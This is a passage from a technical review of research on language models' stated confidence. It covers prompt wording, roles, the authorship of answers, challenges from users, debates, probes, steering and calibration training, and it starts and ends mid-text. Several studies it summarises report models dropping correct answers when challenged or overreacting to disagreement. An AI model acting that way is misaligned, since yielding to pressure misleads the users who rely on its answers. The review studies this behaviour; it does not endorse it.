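| Xia and colleagues | Ten answer prompts, seven confidence prompts | Yes | No |
| Kale | Two phrasings | Yes | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Three formats | Yes | No, scored the labels only |
| *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* | Examples, tone, instructions | With token confidence | No |
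| *I-CALM* | Paraphrases, numerical formats | No | Yes |
| *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* | Three phrasings | No | Yes, after recalibration |
| *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* | Before or after the answer | No | Yes |

None of these studies appears to report both how the same answers rank by stated confidence under two wordings of the confidence request and how well each ranking separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that researchers rarely report calibration, stated confidence and robustness to prompts for the same models and examples.

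### A more complete test

A researcher could fill this gap by fixing a set of answers, asking for confidence under each wording in a separate call, and asking twice under each. The repeats matter because random variation lowers the correlation between wordings even if the wording has no effect. A standard correction from psychology divides the correlation between wordings *A* and *B* by what repetition alone would allow:

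$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

Here $r_{AA}$ is the correlation between two rounds of the same wording. If it were 0.90 for both of Kale's prompts, the observed correlation of 0.84 would be about 0.93 after correcting for noise, so noise would explain most of the apparent disagreement. The researcher would then report the average confidence and AUROC under each wording.

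No published study appears to have reworded the request for a stated reasoning type. Such a test might replace "intuitive" and "analytical" with "quick" and "careful", or reverse the order of the options. The share of answers that keep their label would be a misleading measure of consistency, because many labels could match by chance. If a model labels 90% of its answers analytical under both wordings, two unrelated sets of labels would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a match of 85% would be only 3 points better than chance.

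## Experiments that change the role, the author or the conversation

A prompt can also change the situation in which a model states its confidence. For example, it can tell the model to answer as a layman, present an answer as the user's own, or follow the answer with a complaint. Some of these changes should not affect confidence. An answer is no more likely to be right because it appears in the model's message instead of the user's, so if the model states different probabilities in the two cases, at least one of them is wrong. Advice from an accurate source should change confidence by a definite amount, because it is evidence.

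The studies below mostly show whether accuracy changed along with confidence. They provide much less evidence about whether confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. None of them had the model state its reasoning type, unlike the study of economic choices, where role prompts changed both the stated reasoning type and confidence.

### Expert and lay roles

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions, ten at a time. In one call, each model answered as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate call, it estimated how many of the ten such a person would get right. Estimates were high for experts and low for laymen, but accuracy stayed about the same in every role.

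The confidence request described a third person, A, as a layman in physics, for example, and asked how many questions A could answer. A low estimate was sensible, because a real layman would do badly on PhD-level physics. The role-play failed because a model told to be a layman still answered at its full ability. The mismatch between the estimate and the model's score therefore doesn't show that a role makes a model's estimates of its own ability less accurate.

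A second experiment avoids this problem by telling the model "you are" a person of a certain race, gender and age group, and asking how many questions "you" can answer. Llama and Claude underestimated how many answers they got right in every role, while GPT-4o's estimates were close to its accuracy. Accuracy again hardly changed. The differences between groups are less certain, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists them among those that made models underconfident.

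The shift in the level of stated confidence is enough reason for a developer who adds a role to reset the cut-off, even though an estimate out of ten cannot show whether the role also changes how answers rank by confidence. A change of tone is also a reason to reset it, because praise and criticism raised stated confidence in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, although that test covered only three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

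### Whether the answer counts as the model's own

Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of getting the estimate out of ten with no role involved. The model either answered the questions and made the estimate in one reply, or made the estimate without answering. Leaving out the answers lowered the average ECE over nine sets of questions from 0.247 to 0.145 for Llama, from 0.387 to 0.138 for Claude and from 0.179 to 0.132 for GPT-4o. (These averages come from the nine separate results, because the paper's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to be swapped.)

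Most of the gain seems to come from lower confidence overall. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o got 36% right either way, but its estimate fell from 78% to 25%. On college biology, which was easy for Claude, Claude's ECE rose from 0.079 to 0.171 because its estimates became too low. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, by contrast, found that confidence was usually better calibrated after answering, so the benefit may depend on how overconfident the model is initially.

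One possible explanation is that models overrate answers they can see they have given. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this by putting the same answer in either the model's previous message or the user's, then asking the model how confident it was in that answer. They tested six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. For each question, they used every option in turn as the answer.

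The researchers measured confidence in three ways: as the probability the model gave to the word "true", as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's own message.

| Questions | Models | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrase |
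|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without the options | Six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU | GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The averages combine models with very different gaps. For percentages on MMLU, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

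The answer is the same in both conditions, so accuracy cannot explain these results. Moving the answer to the user's message also improved calibration. On MMLU, ECE fell from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. But three in four of the answers were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowers confidence would improve ECE. Always stating 25% would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's message, the average Brier score was 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases scored better than that constant, and only slightly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear difference between the confidence given to right and wrong answers, and they did not report AUROC.

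Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's message and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

The model's "own answers" here include some it would never have chosen, because the researchers wrote all four options into its message. The request also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the word "your" may account for part of the gap. Even so, a developer can easily paste the model's answer into a user message and ask for confidence there. This will probably make the stated confidence less inflated, but there is little evidence that confidence becomes a better guide to which answers are wrong.

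### Asking a model to reconsider

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked models from 2024 187 yes-or-no questions about causation. They then told the models "Please think again carefully" and treated keeping the first answer as a sign of confidence. They also asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC figures below are calculated from the paper's published shares, with stated confidence split at 95.

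| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Second answer right | 66% | 60% | 45% |
| Kept the first answer | 83% | 39% | 13% |
| Right when it kept the answer | 70% | 89% | 100% |
| AUROC of keeping the answer | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

For two of the three models, keeping the same answer was a better sign of correctness than high stated confidence. But those models' second answers were less accurate than their first, because they abandoned so many correct ones. A developer could therefore get better results by showing the first answer and using the second only to estimate whether the first is correct.

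That signal depends on how the prompt is worded, though. When Pawitan and Holmes first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask for a double-check, Mistral kept 98% of its answers instead of 13%. On a set of logic problems, GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers and 83% of its right ones when asked to think again. They point out that a user who challenged only the wrong answers could mistake this for excellent self-correction. GPT-4 Turbo had stated a confidence of 100 for every answer, including the ones it changed.

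In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, before and after challenging each answer. The challenge was a message drawn at random from a list that ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to an insult or a rival answer. The ECE of stated confidence rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, from 0.295 to 0.403 on average.

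Falling accuracy probably explains part of this rise in ECE. Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at Llama 3.1 8B and found that far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so ECE would have risen even if the model's stated confidence had stayed the same. They don't report how average stated confidence or AUROC changed, so we can't separate the effect of falling accuracy from that of any change in confidence. The drop in accuracy may also be larger than in ordinary use, because the challenges came whether the answer was right or wrong, while real users presumably object more often to wrong answers.

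Stated confidence seems to predict which answers a model will give up. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked confidence on a scale from 0 to 5 while a persuader argued against the model's answer over several turns. Models started out less confident in the answers they eventually abandoned, and their confidence fell further before they switched. But a model can hold firmly to a wrong answer, so this is not evidence about correctness. Asking for confidence also changed how well models resisted persuasion. On one dataset, the robustness score fell by 67 points for a Qwen model and rose by 38 for Llama 3.2 3B.

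Added text can change a model's stated confidence even when it doesn't challenge the answer. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers asked for confidence in a partly finished solution with and without additional context in the prompt. The same reasoning received higher confidence, on average, with the additional context. A developer who measures calibration on isolated questions may therefore see higher stated confidence when the prompt is longer.

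### How far confidence should move

If a model is told how accurate its adviser is, researchers can calculate how much its confidence should change. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced with "xx". The researchers also either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". They measured token confidence, so the results apply to stated confidence only by analogy.

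Suppose the model's confidence in its first answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees. By Bayes' law, its confidence should become

$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

If *p* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.7, *p*′ is 0.63, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. *p*′ is below one half only when *p* is below *a*, so a rational model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily when its first answer was hidden.

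| Adviser's accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. Over all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. The formula for how far confidence should move treats the two models' errors as independent, although the prompt described them as trained on the same data. This doesn't justify the overreaction, because if the models tend to make the same mistakes, disagreement is even weaker evidence against the more accurate one.

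Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never switched answers, and its confidence was 21 points too high. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 39% of the time with its first answer visible, and its final confidence in that answer was 9 points too high. With the answer hidden, it switched 85% of the time, and its confidence in the first answer was 30 points too low. An ordinary chat keeps the answer visible, so the overconfidence from seeing it partly cancels the underconfidence from disagreement, and average confidence can look fairly reasonable despite both errors.

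Two further tests help explain why Gemma tends to keep an answer shown as its own. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when it was hidden (33% and 31%). This agrees with the authorship study, which used a different measure of confidence. In the second test, the researchers gave Gemma the very easy task of saying which of two numbers was even and planted a wrong answer in its name. Gemma changed that answer 75% of the time, so it was not just copying what it saw.

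GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their earlier answers more often when they could see them. Before any advice, Gemma's token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.88. The study does not report how well it did so after the advice.

### A test that needs no answer key

Most tests of confidence require knowing which answers are right. A debate with one winner avoids this, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If each side puts its chance at 80%, together they overstate their chances by 60 percentage points, whoever wins.

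*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) applied this test to ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. In each condition, the models held 60 debates on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, both sides rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Opponents saw each other's ratings only in the "public" condition.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides at 75% or more |
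|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| A model against itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Against itself, numbers public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Against itself, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a 75% chance of winning. That is true of their actual chances, but two sides with different information can each have good reason to expect a win, like two poker players with strong hands. Here, neither side had seen the other's closing speech when it gave its last estimate of its chances.

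The argument becomes airtight when applied to many debates. Exactly half of all debaters win, so well-calibrated forecasts must average 50%, and 83.3% is 33 points too high. Calibration also limits how often both sides can be very confident. Let *q* be the share of debates in which both sides state at least 75%, and *s* the share in which only one does. These debates produce 2*q* + *s* high forecasts, of which at most *q* + *s* can come true. For at least 75% of them to come true,

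$$\frac{q+s}{2q+s}\ge0.75,\quad\text{so}\quad s\ge2q$$

Since *q* + *s* cannot exceed 1, *q* can be at most one third. With different models, it was 61.7%.

The rise in confidence during the debates is also unjustified. One debater may rightly gain confidence as its opponent stumbles, but the average over both sides should stay at 50%. An earlier study found that college debaters were overconfident too, with an average confidence of 65%, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

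One weakness is that the prompt called the number a bet and told models to think of it in dollars, but a bet is not necessarily a probability. Models that were told their chance was 50% bet 50 on average, which suggests that most treated the bet as a probability, as intended. But Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36, with a wide spread.

When asked to consider why the opponent could win, the models raised their stated confidence by about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The instruction nearly stopped the escalation but left most of the initial overconfidence.

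Two debaters who say 90% and 10% pass the test even if the one who says 90% is losing, so passing would not show that confidence predicts the winner. Checking whether the more confident side tends to win requires a reliable verdict, which the study lacked. Its AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

A developer can run a similar check on any question with mutually exclusive answers by asking the model separately how confident it is in each answer. This works even if nobody knows which answer is right. If the totals are usually well above 100%, the model is overconfident.

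## Comparisons with signals the model does not state

The main alternatives to stated confidence are token confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Token confidence and probes require access to more than the model's written replies, and measuring agreement requires asking the same question several times. The studies that compare these signals test whether answers are correct, not whether choices are rational, and none has the model state its reasoning type.

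### What each signal requires

If the tokens of an answer have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, a common version of token confidence is their geometric mean, $(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}$, which doesn't penalise an answer just for being long. On a multiple-choice question the answer is one token, and the score is the probability of the chosen option. Because these probabilities are often too high, researchers rescale them with a constant *T*, which they choose on separate questions with known answers:

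$$c=\frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the log-probability of option *j* and *k* is the chosen option. If two options have probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, setting *T* to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.98 to about 0.88.

Agreement between sampled answers can be measured from the text alone, but sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. Free-form answers also require a way to recognise that "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" are the same answer. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its wrong answer gets a perfect agreement score.

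A probe reads the internal activity at one point in the text, a list *h* of several thousand numbers, and turns it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples where they know the outcome.

| Signal | Access | Extra cost per answer | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short request | None |
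| Token confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | None, unless rescaled |
| Agreement | Text | About nine more answers | A way to match answers |
| Probe | Internal activity | Almost none | Training examples |

Sampling requires much more computation with reasoning models. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated the stability of steps in a model's written reasoning by generating ten alternative continuations from the same point. Even with limits of 20 steps per reply and 200 tokens per continuation, this can require 40,000 extra tokens for one reply.

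Gani and colleagues also found that different internal signals give different results for the same reasoning. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, average token-based confidence was lowest on Humanity's Last Exam. A score that also used the model's internal activity was lowest on multi-step puzzles, and the sampling score was lowest, by a very small margin, on graduate-level science questions. This shows that "the model's internal confidence" isn't a single quantity that every method recovers. They compared these scores with how decisive the wording sounded rather than with a stated number, so their study doesn't rank stated confidence against the alternatives.

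### Two comparisons on small models

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe in their 842-question comparison, where agreement between repeated answers had a better Brier score than stated confidence (0.147 against 0.171). The probe scored 0.152, and always stating the overall accuracy would have scored 0.202. The probe therefore gave about nine tenths of agreement's improvement over that baseline, without needing repeated answers.

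However, the probe read the model's activity before the model had written anything, so its predictions could only reflect the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, and compared it with a classifier based only on which words the question contained. At the earliest layer where the probe was useful, it failed to outperform the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. At its best layer, the probe outperformed the classifier in every combination, though picking the best of 21 layers makes the probe look better than it is.

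*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a wider range of AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for a score based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens, and 0.837 for the best of six probes. Repeated sampling reached 0.999, but a developer couldn't get that figure without the answer key, because Cacioli counted how many of ten sampled answers were correct, not how many matched each other. The score was near perfect mostly because this small model got nearly every question either always right or always wrong.

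### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

These comparisons show that stated confidence often does worse than signals the model does not state, but they don't show what stated confidence measures instead. Kumaran investigated this in June 2026 using a design adapted from rodent experiments in which an animal makes a choice, then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts again.

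In the first stage, the model answers a multiple-choice question. A separate request then shows it the question and its answer and asks for its confidence, either as one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to show the answer to a user (commit) or say "I don't know" (abstain). The first-stage prompts do not mention this later decision.

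Kumaran first tested four models without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B with thinking turned off. Each answered a set of factual questions with four options and a harder set with ten. For each signal, Kumaran computed two AUROCs. The first measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second measures how well it separates answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. The gap is the second AUROC minus the first.

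| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Numerical confidence | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for numerical confidence leaves out Gemma 4 on the harder questions, where it answered 100 more than 98% of the time.

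Token confidence identified right answers better than stated confidence did, and it predicted commitment about as well as correctness. Stated confidence predicted commitment much better than correctness, with an average gap of 0.16 across all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, including the reasoning models described below.

The usual second-stage prompt instructed the models to be cautious and warned that some questions had no correct option. Removing the warning made the models abstain less but did not change the pattern. The decisions were also somewhat sensible, because in every combination the models abstained 3 to 22 percentage points more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

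### Whether a cut-off could explain the gap

A score that only estimates correctness can also produce a gap of this kind, so the gap doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something else. Xia and colleagues simulated a score equal to each answer's chance of being right, and its AUROC for correctness was 0.83. If a model abstained whenever that score was below 0.3, the score's AUROC for commitment would be 1, because the score alone would determine the decision. The gap would be 0.17, about what Kumaran found. Any graded score will tend to show such a gap if a model uses it with a cut-off to decide whether to answer.

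Kumaran raises this objection in the paper and answers it by removing what the two signals share. A linear regression predicts stated confidence from token confidence,

$$\text{stated}_i=a+b\,\text{token}_i+r_i$$

and the remainder $r_i$ is the part that token confidence can't account for. With labelled confidence, this remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. In the reverse analysis, what remained of token confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran argues that if the remainder of stated confidence were further evidence about correctness, it would predict both outcomes, and if it were only noise, it would predict neither.

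The last step fails if the model acts on its noisy estimate of correctness. Suppose stated confidence is the sum of real evidence and an independent error of equal variance, both normally distributed, and the model abstains on the less confident half of its answers. Removing the evidence leaves only the error. The error predicts correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.5), but it predicts which answers the model withheld with an AUROC of 0.83, because it helped determine them. A model that tries to estimate correctness, often gets it wrong, and acts on the result would therefore produce the same pattern.

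In several combinations, the remainder was lower for right answers than wrong ones, with an AUROC as low as 0.40. Independent error wouldn't produce this pattern, but errors that depend on the type of question could. Kumaran also accepts that a subjective estimate can track the truth poorly and still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the signal.

When Kumaran used all three signals together to predict correctness in the non-reasoning models, the stated signals typically contributed about 2% of the explained variation on their own, while token confidence contributed 42% to 87%. Regardless of the argument above, a developer who already has good token probabilities from such a model would gain little by also asking it to state its confidence.

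### Reading and steering the internal state

Kumaran also used one probe on Gemma 4's internal activity to predict whether its answer was correct, and another to predict whether it would later commit to the answer or abstain. Just after the answer, before the model was asked to make that decision, the best AUROCs were about 0.66 for correctness and 0.94 for the decision. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, they were only 0.53 and 0.68. The decision was therefore largely predictable as soon as the model had answered. The correctness probe did no better than the stated and token signals combined, so in this case the internal activity would give a developer little extra information about correctness.

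The steering experiment tested whether activity related to stated confidence can change the decision. Kumaran averaged the model's activity over the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average over the 100 with the lowest. This gives a direction *v*. The same procedure with token confidence gives a direction *u*. The two overlapped moderately, so Kumaran removed the shared part:

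$$v_{\text{orth}}=v-\frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

Pushing the model's activity towards the low-confidence end of this direction just before it decided made it abstain more often. Pushing towards the high-confidence end reduced abstention by a smaller amount, possibly because Gemma 4 abstained only about 15% of the time to begin with. The part of *u* that doesn't overlap with *v* also affected abstention.

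Something specific to stated confidence can therefore influence what this model does. The experiment doesn't show whether that something is a belief about correctness or a readiness to commit, because changing either would change the decision. Kumaran could not repeat the test in Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran then tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on four question sets. Stated confidence again predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16. But this time it was better than token confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where token probabilities were available.

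Stated confidence may have done better in these four comparisons only because token confidence is hard to measure in a reasoning model. Once a model has argued for an answer, the answer's probability is usually close to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. On two question sets, Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asking for the current answer and measuring its probability at that point. For Gemini on a set of hard graduate-level questions, this gave an AUROC of about 0.52, compared with 0.58 after the full reasoning, so Kumaran used the measurement after the full reasoning for that set. Free-form answers needed another method. The four results can help someone choose between these particular measurements, but they don't show that stated confidence predicts correctness well.

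### Where token confidence is read

Where researchers measure token confidence also matters for ordinary models. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token confidence.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of token confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
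|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| A request for a short guess | about 0.72 | 0.702 |
| The original request for a guess and its probability | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence is clearly a better signal than token confidence in the first two rows and a worse one in the last two, although the answers are identical in every row. Between the first row and the last, the AUROC of token confidence rose in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The two signals switched rank in 13 of them, and in 8 the change was too large to be sampling error. The shift also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

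Most of the change came from the instruction, probably because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence. A two-word answer is then improbable even when it is right, and its probability reflects the model's style as much as its knowledge. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

Expected calibration error (ECE) barely reflects the change because it ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. Token confidence went from mostly too low in the first case to too high in the last, but its ECE only changed from 0.309 to 0.308. In both cases, token confidence had a lower average ECE than stated confidence (0.433).

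These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which signal is better. A comparison of the two should measure token confidence under the prompt that produced the answer, because under any other prompt it measures the probability of an answer the model would not have given. Kumaran's tests of non-reasoning models did this and used single-token answers, which removes most of the problem with wording. Both studies favour token confidence under those conditions.

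### How the stated number arises

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that when a user asks for a confidence rating, the model retrieves an assessment it computed while answering, rather than evaluating the question and answer at that moment. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B.

Their experiments rely on the fact that a language model's activity at any point in a text can't depend on later text. They focused on the line break right after the answer, before any request for a rating. Steering the activity there raised or lowered the rating, while steering it one token later had no effect. When they copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence example into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying from another high-confidence example didn't lower the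 rating, so the activity carried information about confidence and not just about a particular answer.

They then blocked information from reaching the point where the model writes its rating. Cutting that point off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. Most ratings did not change in either case, so the line break is an important route for information but probably not the only one.

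The stored judgement included more than token confidence. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the model's stated confidence predicted correctness less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75). Some of the extra variation must therefore reflect something other than correctness, which fits the later finding about commitment.

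Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models have the information they need for accurate confidence but fail to use it. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how many were correct, then trained one probe to predict that accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. But the two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

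That figure is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared groups of ten directions, and found them about as far apart as random groups. The accuracy probe used the model's activity from before it answered, so, like the probes of Ghosh and colleagues, it could predict which questions were hard without detecting whether a particular answer was wrong.

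They also report what they call reasoning contamination. When they asked the model only for its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were slightly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for confidence and a solution together, the directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. The name is a little misleading, because the request to solve the problem was enough to produce this change. No written reasoning could have interfered, since they told the model to state its confidence first and recorded its activity before it had written anything.

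Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to decide how strongly to steer stated confidence on each question. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.351 to 0.033 and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.360 to 0.107. These results are good evidence that the steering works, but the method takes a lot of computation because each confidence score is an average of 50 steered replies. A developer with this much access to the model could use the probe's prediction instead.

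*Wired for Overconfidence* traces inflated confidence to particular components in two 3-billion-parameter models. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced its answer with the right one. They focused on cases where this made the model *less* confident, and looked for the components behind the difference between the scores it gave to high confidence numbers and to low ones.

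A small part of the network, mostly in its middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Keeping only 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The same components mattered on different question sets. They responded to the model having committed to an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer was right.

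Weakening these components made the model's stated confidence far less inflated. On questions about obscure subjects, steering cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.570 to 0.063. Stronger steering lowered it further, to 0.020, but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy was the same at both strengths because the steering came after the model had answered. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score therefore implies that stronger steering made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though its average level improved.

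### Training a model to state a better number

Training can also lower a model's average stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut the overconfidence of Llama 3 8B from 52 percentage points to under 5. It is harder to teach a model to state lower confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that reflects how often its repeated answers to a question are correct. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training target was 95% confidence if all ten answers were right, 5% if none were, and a value in between for the rest. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria before running the evaluation.

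The registered method failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. It trained the model only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it mistakes. This removed almost every example with a low confidence target, so the model learned to give 95% confidence nearly every time.

Cacioli then dropped this filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A control that received the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. But it now stated almost only two values:

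| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

The two confidence values are useful for filtering answers but inaccurate as probabilities, since each is off by about 17 or 18 points. A developer could correct that by relabelling them 77% and 22%. The lost accuracy is a more serious problem, because the model still got only 49.7% right. Training on wrong answers can't fully explain the loss, which was just as large when training excluded them. Cacioli chose the change after seeing the first result and presents the success as exploratory, so it needs a new test.

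The failure and the rescue both depended on which confidence values the model saw in training. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed why the same issue limits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies that it produces itself. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies before this training began. If a model states value *i* with probability $\pi_i$, the average reward for that value is $u_i$, and the average reward over all values is $\bar u$, then the push towards stating it more often is

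$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

If rewards differ by at most 1 and the model states a confidence value once in a thousand replies, training pushes it toward that value by at most 0.001, however well the value would have scored. The model therefore mostly learns to choose better among the high values it already uses.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, shows the model examples of varied confidence before reinforcement learning starts. They sampled 50 replies to each question and gave each reply the target

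$$c^*=\tfrac12q+\tfrac12z$$

where *q* is the share of the 50 that were right, and *z* is 1 if this reply was right and 0 if not. When 30 of the 50 are right, right replies get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average is still 0.6. Because 61% of the targets came out as exactly 0 or 1, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value, which guards against the two-value habit that Gemma picked up. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones.

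The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained with one of the five reinforcement learning methods tested. All the training questions were mathematical. Each pair of columns shows averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
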